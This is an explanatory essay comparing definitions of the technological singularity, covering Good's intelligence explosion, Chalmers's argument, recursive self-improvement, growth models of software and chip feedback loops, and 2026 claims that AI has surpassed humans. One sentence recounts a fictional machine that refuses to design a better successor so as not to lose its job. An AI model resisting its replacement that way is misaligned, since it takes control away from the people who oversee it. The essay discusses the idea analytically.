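# The technological singularity: competing definitions and how plausible each is on current evidence

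## Where the term comes from and what a definition must state

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology changes human life so deeply that the past is no longer a guide to the future. The term has at least two definitions. On the older, recursive-improvement definition, the singularity is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve AI, and each improvement increases the capacity to make the next. On the digital-life definition, which has spread since 2021, it is the point when people's lives in virtual environments (computer-generated places where they act and meet) take up more of their time, or matter more to them, than their physical lives.

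AI could improve very quickly without people spending most of their waking hours in headsets, and that shift could happen even if AI research stood still.

### Ulam's report of von Neumann

Both camps can claim to trace the term to a single sentence in Stanislaw Ulam's memorial article for his friend John von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, written for the American Mathematical Society, recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster advance of technology and "changes in the mode of human life". These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

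The wording of the singularity sentence is Ulam's. In the sentence just before it, he quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity's interests may change and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". The singularity sentence is not in quotation marks, and Ulam leaves open which of the two men supplied the word. He wrote the sentence quickly. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that he sent a draft containing it to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957 and apologised for the draft's haste. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word, and Ulam later revised other phrases but left this sentence alone.

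Later writers often shorten Ulam's sentence. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, and the blogger Nikola Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, both replace "changes in the mode of human life" with an ellipsis and attribute the words directly to von Neumann. Readers who see only the short version will think the conversation was about technology alone, which suits the recursive-improvement camp. The full version gives the digital-life camp only slight support, since a change in the mode of life could be almost anything. Neither camp's definition appears in the sentence. Ulam mentions no machine that designs a better machine (the statistician I. J. Good supplied that argument in 1965) and no virtual world.

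The idea of runaway acceleration is older still. Fisher and Severini trace it to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration" after studying how fast coal output doubled. Adams later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Steady doubling never reaches infinity by a finite date, though some faster growth curves do.

### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

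In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having an ordinary value, often because it goes to infinity. The table follows four quantities that all start at 1. The linear one gains 1 a year, and the exponential one doubles every year. The S-curve begins by doubling but has a ceiling of 1,000. The hyperbola is 10/(T − t), where t is the number of years elapsed and T is a fixed date, here year 10. The factor of 10 makes it start at 1.

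| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | S-curve | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 31 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 339 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 10.9 | 955 | 489 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 11 | 1,017 | 504 | 1,000 |
| 9.999 | 11 | 1,023 | 506 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 506 | infinite |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 999 | no meaning |

For most of the decade the hyperbola looks the least dramatic of the four. It takes nine years to catch the linear series and overtakes the exponential only in the last four days. The doubling times explain why. The exponential doubles once a year, so it is finite on every date. The hyperbola takes five years to double the first time, two and a half years the second, one and a quarter the third, and so on. Those intervals add up to ten years, so it doubles infinitely many times before year 10.

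Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. It arises when growth feeds on itself more strongly than exponential growth does. An exponential grows at a speed proportional to its size, dx/dt = kx. If the speed instead rises with a higher power of the size, dx/dt = kx^(1+δ), then any δ above zero, however small, produces an infinity at a finite date, as Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. The hyperbola in the table has δ = 1. Ulam's adjective "essential" also has a technical sense. Near an essential singularity, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value rather than simply growing. Two mathematicians would have known this, but we cannot tell from one sentence whether either of them meant it.

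Real quantities do not become infinite, even when their past growth fits a curve that does. World population took more than 1,600 years to double from 300 million to 600 million. It then went from 1 billion to 2 billion between 1804 and 1927, and reached 4 billion in 1974. Shrinking doubling times like these are characteristic of hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. An analysis from around 1960 put that date at 2026. Johansen and Sornette, with forty more years of data, preferred 2052, give or take ten years, though a simpler fit of theirs gave 2078. When they made these estimates, the growth rate had already peaked, at 2.1% a year in 1970. The year 2026 is nearly over and there are some 8 billion people. Johansen and Sornette treat every singularity as an idealisation, a sign that the system will switch to another regime before the date arrives, so they do not see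 this kind of result as simply a failure of the model. It is sensible to read a model of AI progress that reaches infinity in a particular year the same way.

People often use "singularity" in a weaker sense, for the steep right-hand end of an exponential chart. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, criticizes this use in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. If one extends the chart by ten years, the stretch that looked vertical now looks flat, and a new vertical stretch appears at the new edge. Benjamin Franklin, drawing the same curve in 1800, would have found the singularity in 1800. This objection seems decisive against anyone who reads a date off an exponential. But Kelly goes too far in concluding that the notion is meaningless, because a hyperbola's date T does not depend on how the chart is drawn.

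An S-curve describes many things that spread or grow towards a limit. At year 5 in the table, the S-curve is at 31 and the exponential is at 32, a gap that noisy data would hide. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, found that forecasts made by fitting an S-curve tend to be poor unless the data already run past the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up. A sceptic can therefore reasonably say that AI progress will level off eventually, since all growth does, but cannot work out when from the early part of the curve.

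### The black hole

Physicists also use the word, for the point at the centre of a black hole where density becomes infinite in the equations of general relativity. The event horizon lies some distance out from that point and is the surface from within which no signal escapes. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who brought the term to a wide public in 1983, compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", in the passage that Danaylov reprints. He meant that nobody can see past that arrival, but this is a property of the horizon, not the centre, and writers have confused the two ever since.

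A black hole's horizon is only an analogy for the limits of forecasting. Physicists can calculate where a horizon lies from the black hole's mass, but nobody has a similar equation for history. People who live through a technological upheaval can later check which forecasts were right, whereas an observer who stays outside a black hole never learns what happened inside. Forecasting also gets harder gradually, but a signal either escapes a black hole or does not.

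### Four questions for any definition

The lack of an agreed definition began to matter more in 2026, when several prominent people announced that the singularity had arrived. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes Altman as saying in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity". The payments company Stripe (2026) told its investors that the singularity had begun on 1 January. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said much the same to economists and bankers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter had already answered Altman in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), writing that the term "has a precise meaning" and that today's AI does not meet it. But Danaylov lists sixteen definitions and invites readers to add another, which suggests that the term has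 no single precise meaning.

Four questions help to sort out who is disagreeing with whom:

1. What quantity changes?
2. What drives the change?
3. Is the singularity a threshold or a process?
4. What observation would show that it had happened, or had failed to happen?

The people who made these announcements were referring to different quantities. Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* (2026) cited the number of new businesses launching on its platform each month, which had gone into a "parabolic rise", though the speaker admitted to being "a bit tongue in cheek". A parabola eventually falls behind any exponential and never reaches infinity. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, meant the pace of science and technology as a whole. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports Elon Musk's version, that AI is "already superhuman at many things", which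 is about how good AI is, not how fast it improves. On the digital-life definition, the quantity is either hours or how much people care about what happens in those hours. These quantities could change independently, so evidence about one settles little about the others.

Naming the driver of the change helps show what could stop it. A loop in which AI improves AI might stall for lack of chips or ideas, and a migration into virtual environments might stall because people find them tiresome. Some definitions name no driver, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained about this. An old list of questions and answers by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. Yudkowsky asked what made such a moment interesting apart from its definition. On this view, a thesis needs premises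 and consequences as well as a label. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) presents a more unusual driver, anticipation. It uses "social singularity" to mean the upheaval that begins when people act as though the technological singularity were already under way or bound to come.

The meaning of "we are in it" depends on whether the singularity is a threshold or a process. ABC News explained Altman's remark as a claim that AI has reached a threshold, the ability to improve itself. Clark speaks of "the early stages", which makes sense only for a process. The recursive-improvement definition describes a process, which can begin and then die out. The digital-life definition marks a threshold at the end of a gradual change, but leaves open whether each person crosses it individually or a whole population crosses it on average.

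Most definitions are weakest at stating what observations would show that a singularity had occurred. Clark expects science to speed up in the coming years, which people can check, but gives no figure for how much faster would count. Riemer and Peter require that a system repeatedly improve itself and that machine intelligence exceed human intelligence. They then argue that the two kinds of intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale. If they are right, no observation could ever show that machines had met the second condition, and it would be more accurate to call that condition undefined than not yet met.

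*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) gives a much more exact definition. It uses a measure of AI capability, I, and defines p as the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when I rises by one percent. Steady exponential growth has p = 1, and the hyperbola in the table has p = 2. A singularity requires p to stay above 1 with no physical or economic ceiling in the way. If p never rises above 1, and the ceilings are real, the paper counts that as proof that no singularity is coming. The test can therefore rule a singularity out, which is a considerable merit. But its result depends on how capability is measured. If capability doubles every year on one scale, p = 1, but the same progress on a logarithmic scale is a straight line, with p = 0. Benchmark scores have no natural scale, so a verdict from this test is only as good as the reason for choosing one scale over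 another.

The idea of a social singularity highlights a further problem. A forecast of runaway AI may frighten people into preventing it, and the forecast would then fail without having been wrong about the technology. A careful forecaster therefore has to state what human response the prediction assumes.

### The standard map

Yudkowsky also divided ideas about the singularity into three schools, a classification that most later discussions use, including the one on the forum LessWrong. The Accelerating Change school, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up further change. The Event Horizon school, Vinge's, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than we can foresee. The Intelligence Explosion school, Good's and Yudkowsky's own, holds that intelligence able to improve intelligence creates a feedback loop.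 The moderate forms of these views support one another, but the strong forms conflict, since nobody can both plot a smooth curve to 2099 and maintain that the future past a certain point is unknowable.

The recursive-improvement definition belongs to the Intelligence Explosion school. The digital-life definition fits none of the three schools, because it concerns where people spend their days and they concern how capable minds and machines become. It also resembles none of the definitions that Danaylov collected in 2012. The digital-life usage took hold only after 2021, with the entrepreneur Shaan Puri's thread about the metaverse, a proposed network of persistent, shared, three-dimensional virtual worlds.

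## The singularity as recursive improvement in machine intelligence

The recursive-improvement definition is more than fifty years older than the digital-life one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" far better than the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

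John von Neumann had come close to this idea in the late 1940s, while working out how a machine could build a copy of itself. He thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, but that above it each machine could build a more complex successor, in a process that "can become explosive". *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes the passage.

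### Good's argument, step by step

Good's few sentences contain four separate claims:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, that machine will be better at it than people are.
3. It will use this ability, and so will the machines it designs.
4. The improvements will be large enough, and continue for long enough, to leave human intelligence far behind.

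Good had no proof that people would build such a machine, but he thought it more probable than not that they would do so within the twentieth century. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had guessed 1978. Both forecasts were wrong, but this does little harm to his argument because none of his other claims depends on a date. His reason for expecting machines to pass the human level was cost. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, but one with the baby Newton's intelligence would cost only a small percentage more than that. B. V. Bowden had objected on British television that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man, because it is easier to make people by the usual method. Good replied that at double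 the cost the machine could probably be ultraintelligent. This reply works only if human intelligence is nowhere near a ceiling for machines, and Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

By Good's definition, the machine surpasses any one man at everything intellectual, including design. But it takes large organisations to design computers, so a machine cleverer than any single engineer might still fail to improve on the joint work of ten thousand engineers. Good partly answers this objection in his 1962 essay, where he says that machines could communicate so closely that it would be a matter of definition whether there was one of them or several, whereas human committees rely on speech. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a higher bar by describing superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of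 humans. The claim about design also assumes that design consists mostly of thinking. If progress depends on slow experiments or new factories, even a brilliant designer will spend much of its time waiting.

Good considered whether the machine would use its ability. In one science fiction story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He said much less about the size of the improvements. "Unquestionably" is too strong here, because each machine could be better than the last while the series approached a limit not far above human intelligence.

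### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to say which part was wrong. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows, provided that no "defeater" gets in the way:

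1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive within centuries too.

These time limits are generous, so the argument does not depend on the short timelines most enthusiasts expect. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Genewein and colleagues now report that many of the largest AI organisations aim to build human-level AI within the next decade.

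A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers means disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He does not count everything that could prevent a singularity, because the argument would then show little more than that there will be superintelligence unless something stops it. A nuclear war that halted research would be consistent with the argument, but the third premise would be false if AI+ could not design anything much better than itself.

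Human-level AI is possible only if the brain is a mechanism whose abilities people can reproduce. Chalmers gives two reasons to believe it is. First, the brain appears to be a physical machine, and a close enough simulation should be able to copy any such machine. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so he can set aside whether a machine that behaves intelligently is conscious.

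The step from AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, so the premise that AI will be produced by an extendible method is better supported than it was in 2010.

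Chalmers supports the last premise with a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose AI++ requires 100 times human intelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th generation exceeds that level. But if a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then a 2.5% gain and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point, which is too little to count as an explosion even if the improvements never end.

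Chalmers defends proportionality by pointing out that a fairly small difference in ability separated Alan Turing from an average person, yet it allowed Turing to design a computer where the average person would have produced nothing important. The example is suggestive, but Turing worked when the general-purpose computer had not yet been invented. Equally able people may achieve much less once the easier discoveries have been made. The recursive-improvement position depends mainly on whether gains in ability outpace the growing difficulty of discoveries, and the growth model below expresses this question in numbers.

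Some critics, including Riemer and Peter at the University of Sydney, deny that human and machine intelligence fall on one scale. Chalmers's argument does not require such a scale. It requires only a capacity, such as programming ability, that helps create systems with more of the same capacity, and a second capacity that people care about and that rises with the first. If programming ability explodes and scientific ability follows, it hardly matters whether the result is called intelligence. The argument must then show that the two capacities rise together. That is more plausible for science than for wisdom, and a correlation found among humans may not hold among machines.

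Chalmers expects that if anything blocks the explosion, it will most likely be a lack of motivation, because people may decide not to build such systems or the systems may decide not to build successors. When he discussed this at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. Their reasoning shows how hard it would be for any one country to halt voluntarily, but it is little evidence of what several countries could agree on.

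### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI doing the work that produces more capable AI, which then does that work better. A system can get better at its task for years without getting better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues, following a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, call this weak RSI. In strong RSI, the system also gets better at making improvements. Self-modification alone ranks below both. For example, a computer virus can rewrite its own code to avoid detection without becoming more capable.

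AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. This process is a loop, because as the program gets stronger, so do the opponents it learns from. But the loop only improves play at a fixed game. The learning algorithm remains the one DeepMind's engineers wrote, and getting better at the game does not make AlphaZero any better at designing its successor.

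The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer. It is a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it carry out programming tasks, and it edits that software. Editing an agent is a programming task, so a version that programs better may also make better edits. Its gains come from these edits, though, not from training a new language model. Zhang and colleagues also note that it depends on outside benchmarks and on criteria that people designed. They judged that no deployed system had convincingly reached strong RSI.

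The system that improves itself may be a whole AI laboratory. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists writing code, analysing papers and generating training data among the jobs that companies already give to AI. A better model makes the laboratory more productive, so it builds the next model sooner. This is recursive improvement even if no program modifies its own code, but the people involved limit its speed. If they still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, and the rest has to wait for them, even infinitely fast AI makes the whole process only ten times faster. A later section examines how much AI has already sped up research.

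A closed loop removes that limit. The AI chooses the research questions, designs and runs the experiments, and trains its successor, which then does the same. It must also be able to tell whether the successor is better. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Practical systems use test scores instead of proof. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which language models that revised their own reasoning without outside feedback often made it worse. A laboratory could therefore automate every research task and still not get reliably better successors if its tests rewarded the wrong thing.

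### Loops through people, chips and many agents

In RSI, each thing made adds to the ability to make the next one. This doesn't require a lone program rewriting itself, so the fact that no program does that well is not enough to dismiss RSI. Yudkowsky gives the example of people who use brain-computer interfaces to become more intelligent and then design the next generation of interfaces. Good thought in 1962 that if machines hit a limit, specially bred human geniuses might carry on the intelligence explosion, and might even remove the limit. Genewein and colleagues discuss large collectives of AI agents as another path to superintelligence, and think it plausible that current models are already improving the training data of their successors.

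In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a particularly simple form of the loop through chips. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while people design the chips. Once AI designs them, a doubling of speed also makes the designers think twice as fast, so two years of their work takes one calendar year. The doubling times keep halving, like those of the hyperbola in the previous section, and speed would become infinite after four years.

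Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since a faster mind is not necessarily a better one. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers life in a virtual society where everything speeds up equally. The inhabitants might notice nothing, but outside observers would soon be unable to follow events.

Solomonoff's series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, however many have come before. This is questionable because improvements in chip design and AI research tend to get harder to find.

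### The growth model

Economists have a standard model of research in which ideas get harder to find. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply it to AI. Call the level of AI software A. Software here means algorithms, training data and everything else that improves AI apart from more computing power, or compute. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, say that software has doubled when an improvement is as useful as halving the compute needed to run an AI. Call the research effort R. Then, with k a constant,

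growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ = 1, doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, the speed less than doubles because researchers get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

Suppose first that a laboratory has a fixed human staff, with λ = 1 and β = 0.8. Every time software doubles, the next doubling takes 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long. To keep progress steady, the laboratory has to keep adding researchers so that R^λ rises as fast as A^β. Each doubling of effort then produces λ/β doublings of software. This ratio is the returns parameter, r, which in this example is 1/0.8, or 1.25.

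If AI does all the research, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers each time the software level A doubles, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R in the equation gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). The next doubling is still 1.74 times as hard, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes 1.74/2, or 0.87, times as long as the last. If β is 1.25 instead, the next doubling is 2.38 times as hard and takes 1.19 times as long, even with twice the researchers. Progress therefore speeds up when r is above 1, is exponential when r is exactly 1, and slows down when r is below 1.

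The table shows how many months each case needs if the first doubling takes 12 months and λ = 1.

| Doublings of software | Total improvement | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 32 times | 46 | 60 | 87 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 70 | 120 | 295 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 87 | 240 | 1,966 |
| No limit | infinite | 93 | never | never |

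In the accelerating case, the intervals form the series 12 + 10.4 + 9.1 + …, which sums to about 93 months. This is a finite-time singularity of the kind described in the previous section, with δ, the extra power in the growth equation, equal to λ − β, or 0.2. The slowing case takes almost 164 years to reach its twentieth doubling, but it never stops. This is much less pessimistic than Chalmers's series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% increases, which levels off near its starting point.

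Solomonoff's doubling times halve at every step. In the model with λ = 1, this happens only if β = 0, meaning that improvements never get harder to find. He took this for granted, but the modern version of the argument can produce acceleration without it.

It needs a further correction because researchers also need compute to run experiments. Davidson and Houlden treat research effort as a mixture of thinking and experimental compute, in which thinking has a weight α (alpha) between 0 and 1. If compute stays fixed while AI supplies more thinking, r becomes λα/β. The accelerating case in the table then accelerates only if α is above 0.8. At 0.7, r falls to 0.875 and progress no longer accelerates. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends a good deal on how far better thinking can make up for limited compute, which a later section considers along with the evidence on r.

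### Why the infinity is not a forecast

No serious advocate expects an infinite amount of anything after 93 months. Hutter thinks the laws of physics probably rule it out. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* points to nearer limits, such as a data centre's power, cooling and memory bandwidth. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to turn the curve into an S-shape long before the date of the infinity, but say nobody knows when those frictions would start to slow growth. The claim worth testing is therefore that growth will be very fast for a period, and it needs a starting speed and a stopping point as well as a value of r.

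Davidson and Houlden account for the stopping point by setting a ceiling on software improvement and reducing r by the same amount with every doubling, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose r starts at 1.25 and the ceiling is 20 doublings away, the near end of their range. After four doublings, r has fallen to 1 and the acceleration ends. The shortest doubling takes about eight months, whereas without a ceiling doubling times would have fallen to days. If the ceiling is about 53 doublings away, the far end of their range, the shortest doubling still takes about five months. They acknowledge that they may lower r too quickly or too slowly, but with a starting value this close to 1, any early decline leaves only a modest acceleration.

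Much of the speed in their forecast comes from a jump in software progress that they expect when AI first takes over all the research, because a company could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their median estimate is that software progress becomes eight times faster at that point. At that speed, the five doublings in the slowing column of the table, where r is only 0.8, take 11 months instead of 87. A laboratory could therefore make very fast progress for a year even though each doubling took longer than the last. Critics who show that r is below 1 have refuted the runaway version of the claim, but they have not shown that progress would be slow.

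Davidson and Houlden put the chance that AI makes more than three years' progress, at recent rates, in under a year at about 60%. They give about 20% to more than ten years' progress in that time, and consider thirty years' progress out of reach without a major change of paradigm. They describe the inputs as partly guesswork, so the percentages are best read as the beliefs of two careful advocates. The estimates are useful because they specify how much progress an "explosion" would involve and how quickly it would happen. The forecast also assumes that each doubling of effective compute, the combined effect of better software and more chips, will continue to improve capabilities by as much as it has in recent years. If later doublings improve capabilities less, software could advance quickly while the abilities that people care about improve slowly.

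### Software alone, or chips as well

The discussion so far has assumed that the number and quality of chips stay fixed. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish this software loop from two hardware loops. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC, and the better chips run more AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build the factories and make the chips.

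They expect r to be around 1 for software and comfortably above 1 for chip technology, and they are most confident that it exceeds 1 for chip production. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which already gives an r of 1. If the robots also improve robot technology at all, r rises above 1, unless raw materials become scarce faster than innovation can compensate. They put the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so the chance that acceleration actually happens is lower.

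The loops can also reinforce one another, because their r values add up in this model. A software loop and a chip technology loop, each with an r of 0.6, would accelerate together although neither could do so alone. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and about 90% with chip production added. However, the strengths of the three loops are correlated, since all three would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to be of little help in research.

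A loop with a high r can still be slow, because r describes how each doubling time compares with the one before, not how long the first doubling takes. If a loop through factories has an r of 2, with λ = 1, and its first doubling takes five years, its formal infinity is about 17 years away. That is more than twice as far off as in the software example, where r is 1.25. The software loop is the one that could surprise people, since it needs no new factories and could run inside a single company. The hardware loops are more likely to keep accelerating, but they require new plants, and outsiders can see those being built.

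## The singularity as a threshold, a limit of prediction or faster change

Many people would call it the singularity if a company built an AI cleverer than any person, even if human engineers did all the design work. Three other definitions also don't require AI to improve AI. Vernor Vinge defines the singularity as a limit on how far people can foresee the future. For the inventor Ray Kurzweil it is the result of a steady acceleration in all technology, and for the economist William Nordhaus it is a sharp and lasting rise in economic growth.

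### AI that is more intelligent than people

*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) uses "singularity" to mean the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. Elon Musk relies on the same idea when he bases his argument on AI being superhuman at many things. Confirming that AI has crossed this threshold would require a fair comparison with people, and such comparisons give conflicting results in late 2026.

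AI has solved mathematical problems that no person had solved. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no practical algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The same month Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain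 kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) explains in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that the answer is no, and that the proof is a counterexample.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the measure, the best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is very fast progress, but the best agent still falls short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten.

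Even this result depends on which humans the agent is compared with. The projects come from trades as different as architecture and video animation, and no single freelancer could match the professionals in all of them. A person who scored 41% would be exceptional, so the agent is probably ahead of a typical adult but behind a team of specialists.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described several thresholds. In June 2026 he predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that in August he thought the smartest models were about as smart as the smartest people and were about to pull ahead. In September he told Axios (2026) that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities".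 Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* reports his view that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. Kurzweil's threshold is stricter than any of these. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

| Crossing point | Proposed date | Position at the end of 2026 |
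|---|---|---|
| Better than everyone at some intellectual tasks | None needed | Passed, in chess as long ago as the 1990s |
| As clever as the cleverest people | About 2026 | Passed in proving theorems, unclear elsewhere |
| More intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | End of 2028 | No agreed unit in which to add it up |
| Able to do everything any person can | 2029 | Not passed: 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index |

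Machines no cleverer than an average person could meet the definition in the third row, if there were enough of them. The fourth definition is the clearest, but it may be of little use as a warning. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter as saying that AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is "hopeless at others any child can do". By that definition, one persistent gap of this kind would postpone the singularity indefinitely, even if AI were already running the world's laboratories.

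One might still define a single threshold by the ability that matters most. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman thinks the creative core of his subject is finding concepts, and that a machine can prove theorems without doing this. In *Will AI kill us all*, Klainerman (2026) contrasts Niels Abel, who proved that no general formula with roots solves fifth-degree equations, with Évariste Galois, who found the theory of symmetry that explains why. Mathematicians have nearly forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's theory transformed algebra. Klainerman sees no sign that AI can do what Galois did, and asks what training reward could lead an AI to discover calculus or general relativity.

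The contrast is a good one, but it sets a very high bar. Hardly any mathematicians have done what Galois did, so a test that AI fails for this reason would put nearly all of humanity below the threshold too. Moshkovitz's opinion of the Unique Games proof also counts somewhat against Klainerman, since a new construction is at least a step towards a new concept. Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the 2026 Fields Medal, predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at proposing conjectures and definitions as well as at proofs. If he is right, AI will also surpass human mathematicians by Klainerman's standard, but that won't establish whether it can manage the other freelance projects.

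### A limit on what people can foresee

Vinge's definition adds a consequence to the threshold. In the 1983 essay that Klainerman quotes, Vinge expected people to create "intelligences greater than our own" soon, after which the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". Vinge (1993) gave his reasons in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that a machine that ran such simulations faster still would be as different from us as we are from other animals, and that our old models of the world would then be useless.

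Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. He suspected that linking people to computers would be easier than building AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems on the human side. His singularity therefore requires greater-than-human intelligence, which need not be artificial.

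Vinge expected that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it were created before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. His window has four years left, while I. J. Good's guess of 1978 has already passed.

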